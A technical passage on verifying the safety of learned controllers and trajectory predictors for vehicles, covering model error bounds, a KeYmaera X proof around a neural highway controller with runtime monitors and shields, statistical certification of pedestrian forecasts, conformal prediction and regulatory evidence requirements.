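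### When a proof about the model holds for the machine

Both designs depend on how far the model is from the real system. Let f now be the model's complete one-step prediction and F the real system, and suppose that from the same state and action they differ by at most e after one step. If the predicted and real states start equal, they are at most e·(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) apart after T steps, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. This is the same sum as for over-approximated reachable sets. The table gives this bound for e = 1 centimetre.

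| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 13 cm | 2.1 m | 26 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 12 m | 1.4 km |

If L is 1.1 and the model takes ten steps per second, a proof that two vehicles stay 5 metres apart in the model guarantees nothing about the real vehicles after 100 steps, or ten seconds. The exact reachable sets that Zhang and Xu computed for two carts in 2026 would need an allowance of this kind before they applied to real carts.

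The limit can be much larger than the actual worst-case error. For a car that coasts at constant speed, L is about 1.05 with steps of a tenth of a second, because an error in speed also becomes an error in position. If each step adds errors of up to 1 centimetre in position and 1 centimetre per second in speed, the formula gives a limit of about 40 metres after 100 steps, while calculating the worst case directly gives a position error of about 6 metres.

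A controller that measures the real state before every action avoids most of this growth, because each prediction covers only one step and the margin only has to cover a single error. If φ can change by at most 4 per metre and e is 5 centimetres, the controller must require a predicted φ of at most −0.2 instead of 0. This stricter condition may leave some states without a safe action, so the search for a safety index has to take the margin into account.

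*System-level Safety Guard* (2023) builds this into a mixed-integer program. It assumes known limits on the model's error and on disturbances in executing the chosen action. If the program has a solution, the actual next state is safe, not just the predicted one. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the solving time can grow much faster.

### Where the error limit comes from

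Someone has to establish the value of e, and measuring the error at many states is not enough, because it could be larger between them. Suppose the measured error is never more than 1 centimetre and every possible state and action is within 5 centimetres of a measured one, using a single scale for all variables. If the model's Lipschitz constant is 1.1 and the real system's is 1.5, the error is at most

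1 + (1.1 + 1.5) × 5 = 14 centimetres

Nearly all of this comes from the gaps between measurements, and it soon becomes impractical to close them as the number of variables grows. The model's constant is determined by its weights, but the constant for the real system has to be derived from physics or assumed.

Researchers more often report an average error. Neural-Swarm2's model had a mean squared error of 6.42 on validation flights, a typical error of about 2.5 grams for a drone that weighs 34 or 67 grams. This shows that the model is useful, but a proof needs the largest error, or in this case the fastest change in the error. Finding such a limit is easier if the network imitates a known formula, as in Wei and Liu's experiments. A verifier could then in principle bound the difference between the network and the formula over the whole region, but this would not show how closely either matches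 a real vehicle.

An error limit also holds only under the conditions for which it was established. The flights with more drones than in training went outside those conditions, and a new payload or a wet road could do the same. In other cases, the model lacks a variable it needs. Shi and colleagues found that standard motor models were inaccurate partly because they ignored the battery's charge. The same command in the same position can produce different motions with a full and a half-empty battery, and a model that ignores the charge cannot predict both. Sudden events such as a skid or contact between two vehicles cause a different problem, because the real system may then have no useful Lipschitz constant.

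The controller can also invalidate the limit by taking the system into states missing from the recorded data. Shi and colleagues faced this problem while collecting their data, because without a model the downwash pushed the drones apart. They therefore trained a first model on two drones, used it to fly them closer together, and repeated the process with more drones. Exact optimization can make the problem worse, because an action may look best only because the model's prediction for it is too favorable.

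In their survey, Garg and colleagues compare four groups of methods for safe multi-robot control. They credit only shielding with safety guarantees both in theory and in practice. Shielding uses a filter to correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, and it requires known dynamics. Replacing those dynamics with a learned model makes the guarantee depend on e. When the model also predicts other vehicles, their controllers are part of the system F, so updating their software can make a previously correct value of e wrong.

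## Highway driving: a safety proof around a neural controller

A proof that relies on a learned dynamics model needs a bound on the model's error, which is hard to establish. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) avoided this problem by writing the equations of motion by hand and using a neural network only to choose actions. They proved that a car that follows a certain rule never hits the car in front, however long it drives. Neither of the two trained networks they checked obeyed the rule. In their simulations, however, software that checked the first network's actions during driving prevented every crash.

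### Two cars in one lane

The scenario comes from a challenge at ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The network controls one car, called the ego car, which shares a straight lane with one other car. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, and moves according to

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a

The acceleration stays constant until a controller changes it, or until the car stops or reaches the top speed V.

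The proof assumes that the other car never reverses, never exceeds V, and never brakes or accelerates harder than fixed limits. Within these limits, the other car's controller in the model can pick any acceleration at any moment, and the proof has to cover every choice.

The ego car's controller runs at least once every T seconds, but not necessarily at regular intervals. Its brakes provide a deceleration that can vary between b and the other car's limit, B.

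Prebet and colleagues wrote this model in differential dynamic logic, which combines programs with differential equations. Their safety theorem has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the start condition holds, the cars are safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. A round can end at any moment, so the proof covers every instant, whereas Dong and colleagues' proof for pairs of robots covers only the end of each time step.

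Proving such formulas is undecidable in general (Platzer, 2025), so no program can find every proof by itself. In KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, a person guides the proof and the program checks each step. Running all eight proofs in the paper takes about three minutes. The proofs use symbols instead of numbers for the braking limits, the reaction time and the length of the cars, so an engineer can insert the values for a particular car without redoing the proofs.

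### The safe distance

Suppose the ego car is behind. In the worst case, the other car brakes as hard as it can and the ego car brakes only at b. If D is the distance between the two cars' positions and L is the length of a car, they stop without touching if

D > L + v_e²/(2b) − v_o²/(2B)

where v_e is the ego car's speed and v_o is the other car's. The second term is the ego car's stopping distance and the third is the other car's. The cars must also be at least L apart to begin with.

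Suppose the ego car drives at 30 metres per second and the car in front at 20, with L = 5 metres, b = 5 metres per second squared and B = 8 metres per second squared. The ego car needs 90 metres to stop and the car in front needs 25, so D must exceed 5 + 90 − 25 = 70 metres.

This is enough only if the ego car brakes immediately. If it does something else, it may not be able to correct its choice for another T seconds. For an acceleration a, the required distance grows by

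(1 + a/b)(v_e·T + a·T²/2)

which covers both the distance travelled in that time and the longer stopping distance afterwards. With T = 1 second, the three actions available to the network have these requirements:

| Action | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Brake | 70 m |
| Hold speed | 100 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 135 m |

If the ego car is currently braking harder than b, the rule still uses only b, because the extra braking force may not last. A separate formula covers gentler braking that stops the car within T seconds.

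The proof for an ego car in front is a mirror image. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates to the top speed, and the ego car has to accelerate to get away from it. But the theorem covers only one other car at a time. An ego car between two others might have to brake for the one ahead and accelerate for the one behind, and the proof does not show that it can avoid both.

### An invariant instead of unrolling

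An invariant is a condition that remains true once it is true. Here it is the condition that the ego car could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. If it holds before a permitted action, it still holds when the controller next runs.
3. Whenever it holds, the cars are not touching.

By induction, the cars never collide. The barrier certificates and sets of safe states described earlier rely on the same kind of reasoning, but here people derived the condition from the physics instead of searching for it or training a network to represent it.

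Suppose the cars in the example are 110 metres apart, and the ego car holds its speed for a second while the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The ego car covers 30 metres and the front car covers 16, so D falls to 96 metres. The front car now travels at 12 metres per second, which raises the distance needed for braking to 86 metres. This leaves 10 metres to spare, the same margin the ego car had under the rule at the start.

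If the ego car had accelerated instead, which the rule forbids at 110 metres, the distance would have fallen to 93.5 metres and the required distance would have risen to 118.5 metres, so the car would then crash even under full braking at b.

The proof handles irregular reaction times by replacing T with the time left until the controller must run again. For example, when the car has held its speed for 0.4 seconds, it has to allow for only the remaining 0.6 seconds, or 18 metres instead of 30.

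The invariant makes unrolling unnecessary. A controller that acts ten times per second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, so unrolling a network with 512 ReLUs over an hour's drive would produce more than 18 million ReLUs, plus the car's physics. With the invariant, a verifier needs only one copy of the network, which it searches for a state where the invariant holds and the network outputs an action that the rule forbids. If no such state exists, the network keeps the car safe indefinitely.

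### Solving the remaining query

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed this way of reducing a proof about a driving system to a single-step query. The query contains squared speeds, and its conditions combine many "and"s and "or"s. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard arrangement, so Teuber and colleagues also built a tool that breaks the query into parts these verifiers can handle:

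1. The tool encloses each curved condition between pieces with straight edges.
2. It divides the input region into tiles that do not overlap and lists the forbidden outputs for each tile.
3. An ordinary verifier searches each tile and returns every region in which the network appears to break the rule.
4. Within each such region the network is linear, so the tool replaces it with a single linear formula and checks the original curved conditions exactly.

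The last step removes false alarms. Suppose the invariant requires a gap of at least v²/200. For speeds between 50 and 100, a crude straight-edged approximation might require a gap of only 12.5. The verifier would then search states that violate the invariant, such as a speed of 60 with a gap of 15, where the required gap is 60²/200 = 18. If the network accelerates there, the verifier reports a counterexample, and the exact check discards it.

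The method is sound and complete, but NP-completeness still applies. A network with N ReLUs can have up to 2ᴺ regions to check, and the worst-case time for the exact check grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice there is less work because many ReLUs are stable and the controllers have few inputs.

### Networks that passed

Teuber and colleagues tested a simpler driving problem, in which the car in front holds a constant speed. Their larger network had 256 ReLUs and chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting some of the practice runs in the regions where it had failed. The tool then took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time, except at very small distances, where an emergency brake can take over. Of four tools that compute reachable sets over time, only one proved anything about the original network,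 taking 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the states were safe for a tenth of a second.

They also analyzed eight aircraft networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise a pilot to climb or descend. They took the invariant from an existing proof about ACAS X, much as Katz and colleagues had suggested, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. Assuming the other aircraft flies level, they proved two of the networks safe and found thousands of counterexample regions in each of the other six. In one counterexample, the pilot is following advice to climb when a network reverses it, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, the two networks that had been proved safe also had counterexamples.

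### Both highway networks failed

The highway problem is harder because the front car can change speed. Prebet and colleagues trained a first network with 512 ReLUs using the simulator that came with the challenge. The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, but even if those drives are a fair sample, its crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The verifier also found many states in which the network breaks the rule.

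They then trained a second network on more emergency braking, using only 32 ReLUs to make verification easier. It had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car, but it failed verification too.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find all counterexample regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in normal simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
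| Crashes when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The last two rows come from simulations that started in the counterexample regions. Not every forbidden action leads to a crash, since the front car may not brake. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers checked the first network with two cars and the second with up to five, and assumed different braking limits for each.

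A few of the second network's crashes were artefacts of the simulator. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the ego car crashed even when it braked immediately, which contradicts the theorem. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the way the simulator moves the cars in short, discrete steps. With shorter steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

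The simulator also contributed heavily to the networks' faults. Its other drivers follow a formula designed for studying traffic jams and rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. By default, the simulator's "brake" command could make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the current one. A proof about the written specification would not have applied to a car with such a command. The researchers changed this setting before training their networks.

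### Checking each action while driving

An engineer can also use the rule without verifying the network. A runtime monitor evaluates the safe-distance formula whenever the network chooses an action. If the rule permits the action, the car carries it out. Otherwise a simple fallback controller takes over and, when the car is following another, brakes. Braking preserves the invariant, so the fallback is always available if the invariant held before.

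The monitor treats the network as a black box, and the amount of computation it needs does not depend on the network's size, so the NP-completeness of verifying networks does not affect it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes the same approach, using the example of a train that must stop before a given point.

A shield is a less drastic version: when the network's first choice is unsafe, it picks the action that the network rates highest among those the rule permits, instead of always braking. Prebet and colleagues tested both versions with their first network. The reward in the table is the score that the network is trained to maximise.

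| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reward 17.63, no crashes | Reward 16.72, no crashes | Reward 17.63, no crashes |
| Front car brakes hard | Reward 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of runs | Reward 16.47, no crashes | Reward 16.47, no crashes |

This is the strongest practical result in the paper, since a network that almost always crashed behind a braking car became safe in the same tests. But the guarantee holds only if the real situation matches the model, and even the simulator did not always match it. The shield was originally designed to work only while the surroundings behave as modelled. Here that condition would have switched it off in most states, so the researchers relaxed it.

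Verifying the network in advance is still useful because it finds faults before anyone drives the car. It can also cover systems that have no obvious fallback, such as an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air the way a car can brake on the road.

### Caution, sensors and other drivers

In normal traffic the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not measurably reduce it. The rule also requires long gaps. With the values used above, a car holding a steady 30 metres per second behind another at the same speed needs about 64 metres of clear road, or roughly two seconds. Another driver may well move into a gap of that size. With a faster controller (T = 0.1 seconds), the required gap falls to about 37 metres.

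Simpler rules can be even more cautious. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues address the same challenge with a published formula that assumes the ego car accelerates throughout its reaction time. In the example, the formula gives 130 metres of clear road, which is equivalent to the 135 metres between positions that Prebet and colleagues require for accelerating. But Bombarda and colleagues' software brakes whenever the gap is shorter, even where holding the speed would be safe.

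All these rules need correct measurements. The highway proof assumes the controller receives the exact positions and speeds of both cars, so a real system would need an extra margin for sensor errors. If the ego car in the example were travelling at 31 metres per second instead of the measured 30, it would need another 6 metres to stop.

The rule can also fail because of limited sensing range. Bombarda and colleagues note that the simulator reports cars only up to 200 metres ahead, which may be less than the safe distance. If the ego car is travelling at 40 metres per second towards a stationary car 203 metres ahead, it cannot detect that car yet, so it holds its speed for a second. The distance is then 163 metres, which leaves 158 metres of clear road, but the ego car needs 160 metres to stop.

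In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues compared verification with experiments on a real car controlled by a neural network. Verified behaviour correlated strongly with safe behaviour in surroundings similar to their model, but they also identified patterns of faults in the car's laser sensor.

Prebet and colleagues also assume that the software around the network correctly translates its scores into an acceleration. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) address this assumption with a framework for verifying the code of driving controllers. The proof also uses exact real numbers, so it does not cover rounding errors. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, study how to preserve guarantees over unlimited time when a controller computes with limited precision.

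Other drivers can break the assumptions in ways that no controller can prevent. If the front car hits an obstacle and stops on the spot, it doesn't travel the 25 metres assumed in the formula, so the ego car needs a gap of 95 metres instead of 70. A car may also change lanes and appear 40 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second. The invariant is then false, and the theorem no longer guarantees safety. The ego car can still avoid a collision by braking if the new car keeps its speed, but not if the new car brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

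The limits are therefore as important as the proof. An engineer could assume harder braking by the car in front, or weaker brakes on a wet road, but either assumption makes the required distances longer. If b were 3 instead of 5, the 70 metres in the example would become 130.

### What a learned model of the other car would change

A learned model could make the ego car less cautious. If the model correctly predicted that the front car would hold its speed of 20 metres per second, the ego car could wait to brake until the distance was just above 15 metres instead of 70. But if the front car's driver then braked hard, a crash would be unavoidable.

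The hand-written model allows the other car every acceleration within the limits, instead of predicting what its driver will do. The proof therefore holds whether the other car has a distracted driver, an aggressive one, or a neural controller, and however it reacts to the ego car. A proof that used a single learned prediction would cover only drivers who behave as predicted.

Adding an error limit would restore the guarantee but could remove the benefit of using the model's prediction. If the model predicts gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared and the driver might brake at 8, the error limit has to be at least 7, so the proof must still allow for braking at 8.

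The proof would also become harder. With constant acceleration, a car's stopping distance is a simple formula, so people could find the invariant and KeYmaera X could check it symbolically. A learned model would put a second network into the part of the system that describes motion. Someone would have to find a new invariant, verify that the network's predictions preserve it, and repeat this after each retraining. Teuber and colleagues point out that the logic's proof rules were not designed for the numerical computations inside large neural networks.

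Learned forecasts of other road users can still be useful if the safety check does not depend on them. The controller can use a forecast to choose among the actions the rule permits, for example easing off early when the car ahead will probably slow down. A wrong forecast may make the ride slower or less comfortable, but the safe distance still depends only on the assumed limits.

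## Predicting road users: statistical guarantees and the evidence regulators accept

On a highway, a safety rule can allow for every acceleration the other car is capable of, but on a crowded street, a car that allowed for every step a pedestrian might take would often be unable to move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Automated cars therefore use trajectory predictors, the learned multi-agent models closest to everyday use on roads. These networks are too complicated for complete verifiers, so researchers have developed guarantees based on sampling, and regulators rely mainly on tests and audits.

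### The size of a current predictor

*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) describes a typical recent design. The model is a transformer, a network that computes how much each part of its input should influence every other part. It divides motion into short standard movements and predicts the next one for every road user in the scene. The version that performed best has 7 million parameters and a larger one from the same family has 102 million, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

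Verifiers have handled larger networks when only a few inputs could vary, so size alone would not rule out a proof. But a predictor that observes eight positions for each of ten people has 160 inputs, and sensor errors can affect all of them. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another, so they are not piecewise linear like ReLU networks. Even small transformers cause many timeouts in the verification contest.

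Many predictors also use random numbers, so the same observations can lead to different forecasts. MID, for example, turns random noise into a path in many small steps, each of which runs the network again. A single forecast took about seven seconds on a desktop computer.

### Replacing the predictor with a linear formula

*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small errors in the observed positions could make a forecast inaccurate, using recordings of pedestrians in five public scenes. The predictors took 3.2 seconds of movement as input and forecast the next 4.8 seconds as 12 positions. Each observed coordinate could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, for the pedestrian and for everyone nearby. The forecast's average distance from the pedestrian's actual path, over the 12 positions, had to stay within 1 metre.

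TrajPAC treats the predictor as a black box:

1. It draws random errors within the limits, runs the predictor on each altered input and measures how far the forecast is from the true path.
2. It fits a linear formula to these distances, using linear programming to make the largest deviation, λ, as small as possible.
3. It computes the formula's maximum over all permitted errors and adds λ.

TrajPAC answers "yes" if the total is below 1 metre. Otherwise it looks for an actual counterexample and answers "no" if it finds one and "unknown" if it doesn't.

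The guarantee depends on the number of samples, K. Suppose the predictor observes T positions for each person and the pedestrian has N neighbours. If

K ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

then, with confidence of at least 1 − η, the formula is wrong by more than λ for at most a fraction ε of random errors. Zhang and colleagues set both ε and η to 1%. For a pedestrian with nine neighbours and eight observed positions each, the formula requires about 33,000 samples.

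A "yes" can therefore be wrong for up to 1% of the permitted errors, so TrajPAC is not sound in the way that verifiers are. This matters most if an attacker manipulates the input, because they would look for those errors. However, a standard attack on two of the predictors found no counterexample to any "yes".

The results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Without added errors, the predictors AgentFormer and MemoNet were about equally accurate, with average distances of 0.39 and 0.40 metres on 15 recorded walks. But TrajPAC found counterexamples for AgentFormer on 13 of these walks and for MemoNet on 2. All these figures use the best of 20 forecasts, which is generous because a car cannot know in advance which forecast will be best.

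### Smoothing the predictor

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) changes the predictor itself to make it easier to certify. The method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the observed positions 100 times, filters out part of the noise, and runs the predictor on each version. The smoothed forecast is the median of the 100 forecasts, computed separately for each coordinate.

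The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an error of size R shifts the observed positions, it also shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the distribution of forecasts can change. For any error up to R, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original forecasts:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy runs put a pedestrian less than 4.2 metres ahead and 69% put her less than 5 metres ahead, no error up to R can move the median outside the range from 4.2 to 5 metres. With σ = 0.4, the percentiles are the 40th and 60th. More noise thus tends to narrow the range, but it also makes the forecast less accurate.

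R limits the combined error in all the observed positions. If all nine are off by the same distance, that distance can be at most 3.3 centimetres.

The table shows results for three predictors. The fourth column gives the largest distance the certified range allows between the final forecast position and the true one. The last column gives the share of cases in which a neighbour walks through the certified range.

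| Predictor | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified worst case | Neighbour inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, and a smoothed forecast took less than a tenth of a second on a graphics card. But the certified ranges are wide for a crowded street. The smoothed forecasts themselves collided with a neighbour in only 9% to 11% of cases. In these tests, Bahari and colleagues added noise to only one person's positions. When they added it to everyone's, the certified distance around EqMotion's final position grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

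They describe their guarantee as certain and TrajPAC's as only probabilistic. The difference is smaller in practice, because the theorem uses exact percentiles but the experiments estimate them from 100 runs. A strict certificate would need a wider range to allow for sampling error.

### Certifying every forecast

For predictors that give several forecasts, Bahari and colleagues certify only the one closest to the true path. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, also certify the whole set. They add noise to the input many times and estimate the probability p that practically all the resulting forecasts stay within a distance s of the true path, on average over the path. If p is above 1/2, the certified error is

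R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.3 metres and p = 84%, for example, R is 0.3 metres.

They tested four predictors on one pedestrian outside a hotel. With s = 2 metres, two of them reached a certified error of 0.73 metres, the most that 1,000 noisy inputs can establish for this σ. The other two got no certificate with s = 2 metres. With s = 3 metres, their certified errors were 0.25 and 0.17 metres.

The certificate guarantees only that, after any error up to R, at least half of the noisy inputs would still give acceptable forecasts. An average distance of 2 metres between the forecast and the actual path can also be the difference between the pavement and the road. Because TrajRS compares forecasts with the path the pedestrian later took, it can certify only recorded cases. It can be used to evaluate a predictor before use, but it cannot show whether a moving car's current forecast is safe.

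Smoothing may still be worthwhile without a certificate. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) reports that smoothing consistently reduced errors under attack, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

A robust forecast can still be wrong. A predictor that ignores its input and always gives the same path is perfectly robust, because no sensor error changes its output. Planning a car's path requires knowing how far real pedestrians stray from the forecast.

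### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures this directly, using recorded runs that were not used in training. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applies it to planning a car's path among pedestrians.

In the simplest version, every calibration run gets one score, which is the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any time during the run. One then sorts the k scores and picks the one with rank

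p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where δ is the permitted error level and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and an error level of 5%, p = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the 190th smallest score becomes the margin.

If the next run comes from the same source as the 199 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The probability that it is among the lowest 190 is therefore at least 190/200 = 95%. This holds for any predictor, however large or inaccurate, but an inaccurate predictor gets a large margin.

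Suppose the 190th score is 1.4 metres and the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from every pedestrian. If the car can always find a plan that stays 1.9 metres from the predicted positions, it keeps the required distance in at least 95% of runs.

Lindemann and colleagues calculate a separate margin for each time step and divide the error level among the steps. With 20 steps, each gets 0.25%, and with 2,000 calibration runs the margin for each step is its 1,996th smallest score. The car replans at every step, so it can use fresh forecasts and smaller margins for the near future.

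They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, at a junction with four pedestrians. After calibration with 1,500 runs, the car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 test runs, where the 5% error level allows 5. But the tested controller differed from the one in the theorem. It used the smallest margin found at any time for each forecast length, and it could relax the distance requirement when no plan satisfied it. The result is evidence that the method works in simulation, but the 95% guarantee does not strictly apply to the tested controller.

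### What "with probability 95%" averages over

The 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the next run. Someone who collected 199 new runs before every drive would get a safe margin at least 95% of the time. A manufacturer would normally calibrate once and keep the result, and its 199 runs may have been unusually easy to predict, which could make the margin too small.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a version of the guarantee that applies to a single calibration set. For 199 runs and a 5% error level, the true success rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 190 and 10. Its mean is 95%, but about one calibration set in twenty gives a rate below 92.2%. Being 95% confident that the rate is at least 95% requires using the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th.

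The guarantee also averages over all situations. Suppose a child runs into the road in 4% of runs, and the predictor is wrong every time. The overall success rate can still be 95% if the predictor fails for other reasons in no more than 1% of runs. A regulator who wants a guarantee that covers children would need a separate calibration set of runs with children.

The calculation also assumes that the next run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. This assumption fails if a manufacturer calibrates a car in one city and sells it in another, or calibrates it in summer and the car is later driven in snow. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops a planner for such changes, including shifts in traffic density, visibility and social norms. The planner uses robust conformal prediction, which increases the margin to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the original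 one.

For example, if a change in traffic can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, calibrating for 98% coverage guarantees at least 95% after the change. With 199 runs, this means using the 196th smallest score. However, someone has to justify the 3-point limit, and calibration data from the old city does not show how different the new one is.

### When pedestrians react to the car

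A car can also invalidate its calibration by driving differently. Pedestrians who crossed in front of a slow, cautious car may wait for a faster one. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the car's actions do not influence pedestrians, which they acknowledged is only approximately true. This assumption seriously weakens a guarantee about interacting agents.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, demonstrated the problem in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car but the predictor ignores this reaction. The pedestrian was supposed to stay within the margin in 90% of runs, but the rate fell to almost zero when the margin was calibrated only once. Recalibrating after each change without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction also gave rates near zero in the early rounds. The pedestrian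 could leave the margin without being hit, because it moved away from the car, but the guarantee no longer held.

Their solution is to reduce the margin gradually. The car starts with a margin large enough to be safe, drives many times, and measures the margin q that this driving style would have needed. A smaller margin changes the car's path, which changes the pedestrian's. If κ is a limit on how far the pedestrian's path can change per metre of change in the margin, the next margin is

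r_new = (q + κ·r_old) / (1 + κ)

whenever q is smaller than the old margin. Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5. The new margin is then 1.2 metres. The car keeps 0.4 metres more than the data suggest, because reducing the margin by 0.8 metres could move the pedestrian by up to 0.4 metres.

In the simulation, this method kept the 90% rate while the margin fell to about 0.78 metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tested it on a drone among five others, where the margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre. All the methods they compared avoided collisions in the drone test, probably because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions.

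κ is hard to find for real people. It requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react, and a pedestrian about to cross may change her mind because of a tiny change in the car's speed. The proof that the margins settle requires κ to be below 1/3, but the drone test used 0.6. The method also needs many runs with each new driving style (1,000 in the pedestrian simulation), which is easy in a simulator but slow on a road.

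Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but without adding an allowance for the next change. They use the same fixed-point theorem as for contracting systems to prove that the process converges if each round's change in behaviour is smaller than the previous one by at least a fixed factor. Their guarantee applies once behaviour has stopped changing. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. A car on a public road must also be safe during the early rounds, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' approach is safer if a credible κ exists.

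### What approval requires

No major approval rule for cars or aircraft requires a formal proof about a neural network. The rules mostly require a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe enough. Each claim in the argument needs evidence, which can include a formal proof.

| Document | Status | Formal proof about a network | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not yet in force | Not required | Safety case, audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests, reports from service |
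| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Not required | Description of the safety concept, audit, simulation, track and road tests, reports from service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not required, but usable as evidence | Safety requirements for the AI component, checks on training data, tests, monitoring |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Not required, but usable as evidence | Safety case, independent assessment, measurements in service |
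| EASA guidance on machine learning | Guidance | Not required, but a recognised option | Checks on data and training, tests of stability and robustness, monitoring |

The UN's vehicle forum scheduled its vote on the new regulation for June 2026. Governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so even on that schedule the regulation could not take effect before about January 2027. The EU regulation already covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Both regulations require assessment of the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer could submit a proof about a network only as supporting evidence.

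ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends existing car safety standards to artificial intelligence. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. Both leave the manufacturer to choose and justify its methods.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards formal methods. In a 2023 report with the aerospace company Collins, it studied how they could show that a network's output remains stable when its input changes slightly. Its guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, but not yet aircraft that fly without human oversight.

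Grese and Pasareanu give more detailed advice on formal verification in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York. They recommend using verifiers to find the smallest input change that alters a network's decision. They note that such proofs cover only small regions around individual inputs. To cover more, developers can group similar data points and verify a larger region around the centre of each group. The system can then check during operation whether an input falls inside a verified region. If it doesn't, no proof applies.

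Approval tests check for failures in selected situations. Manganaris and colleagues call the search for violations falsification and note that it gives weaker guarantees than verification. To use tests as evidence of a low failure rate, one needs to know how many are enough.

### How much testing is enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So about 3/p trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below p.

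| Claimed failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | About 60 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

The last row is relevant to cars because the EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. Supporting a claim that a system meets this target by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

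Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years.

Conformal prediction has this problem too. For an error level δ, it needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration runs. With fewer runs, the rank p exceeds the number of scores and the margin is infinite. An error level of 5% requires 19 runs, while an error level of one in 10 million requires almost 10 million.

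### Is statistical evidence sufficient?

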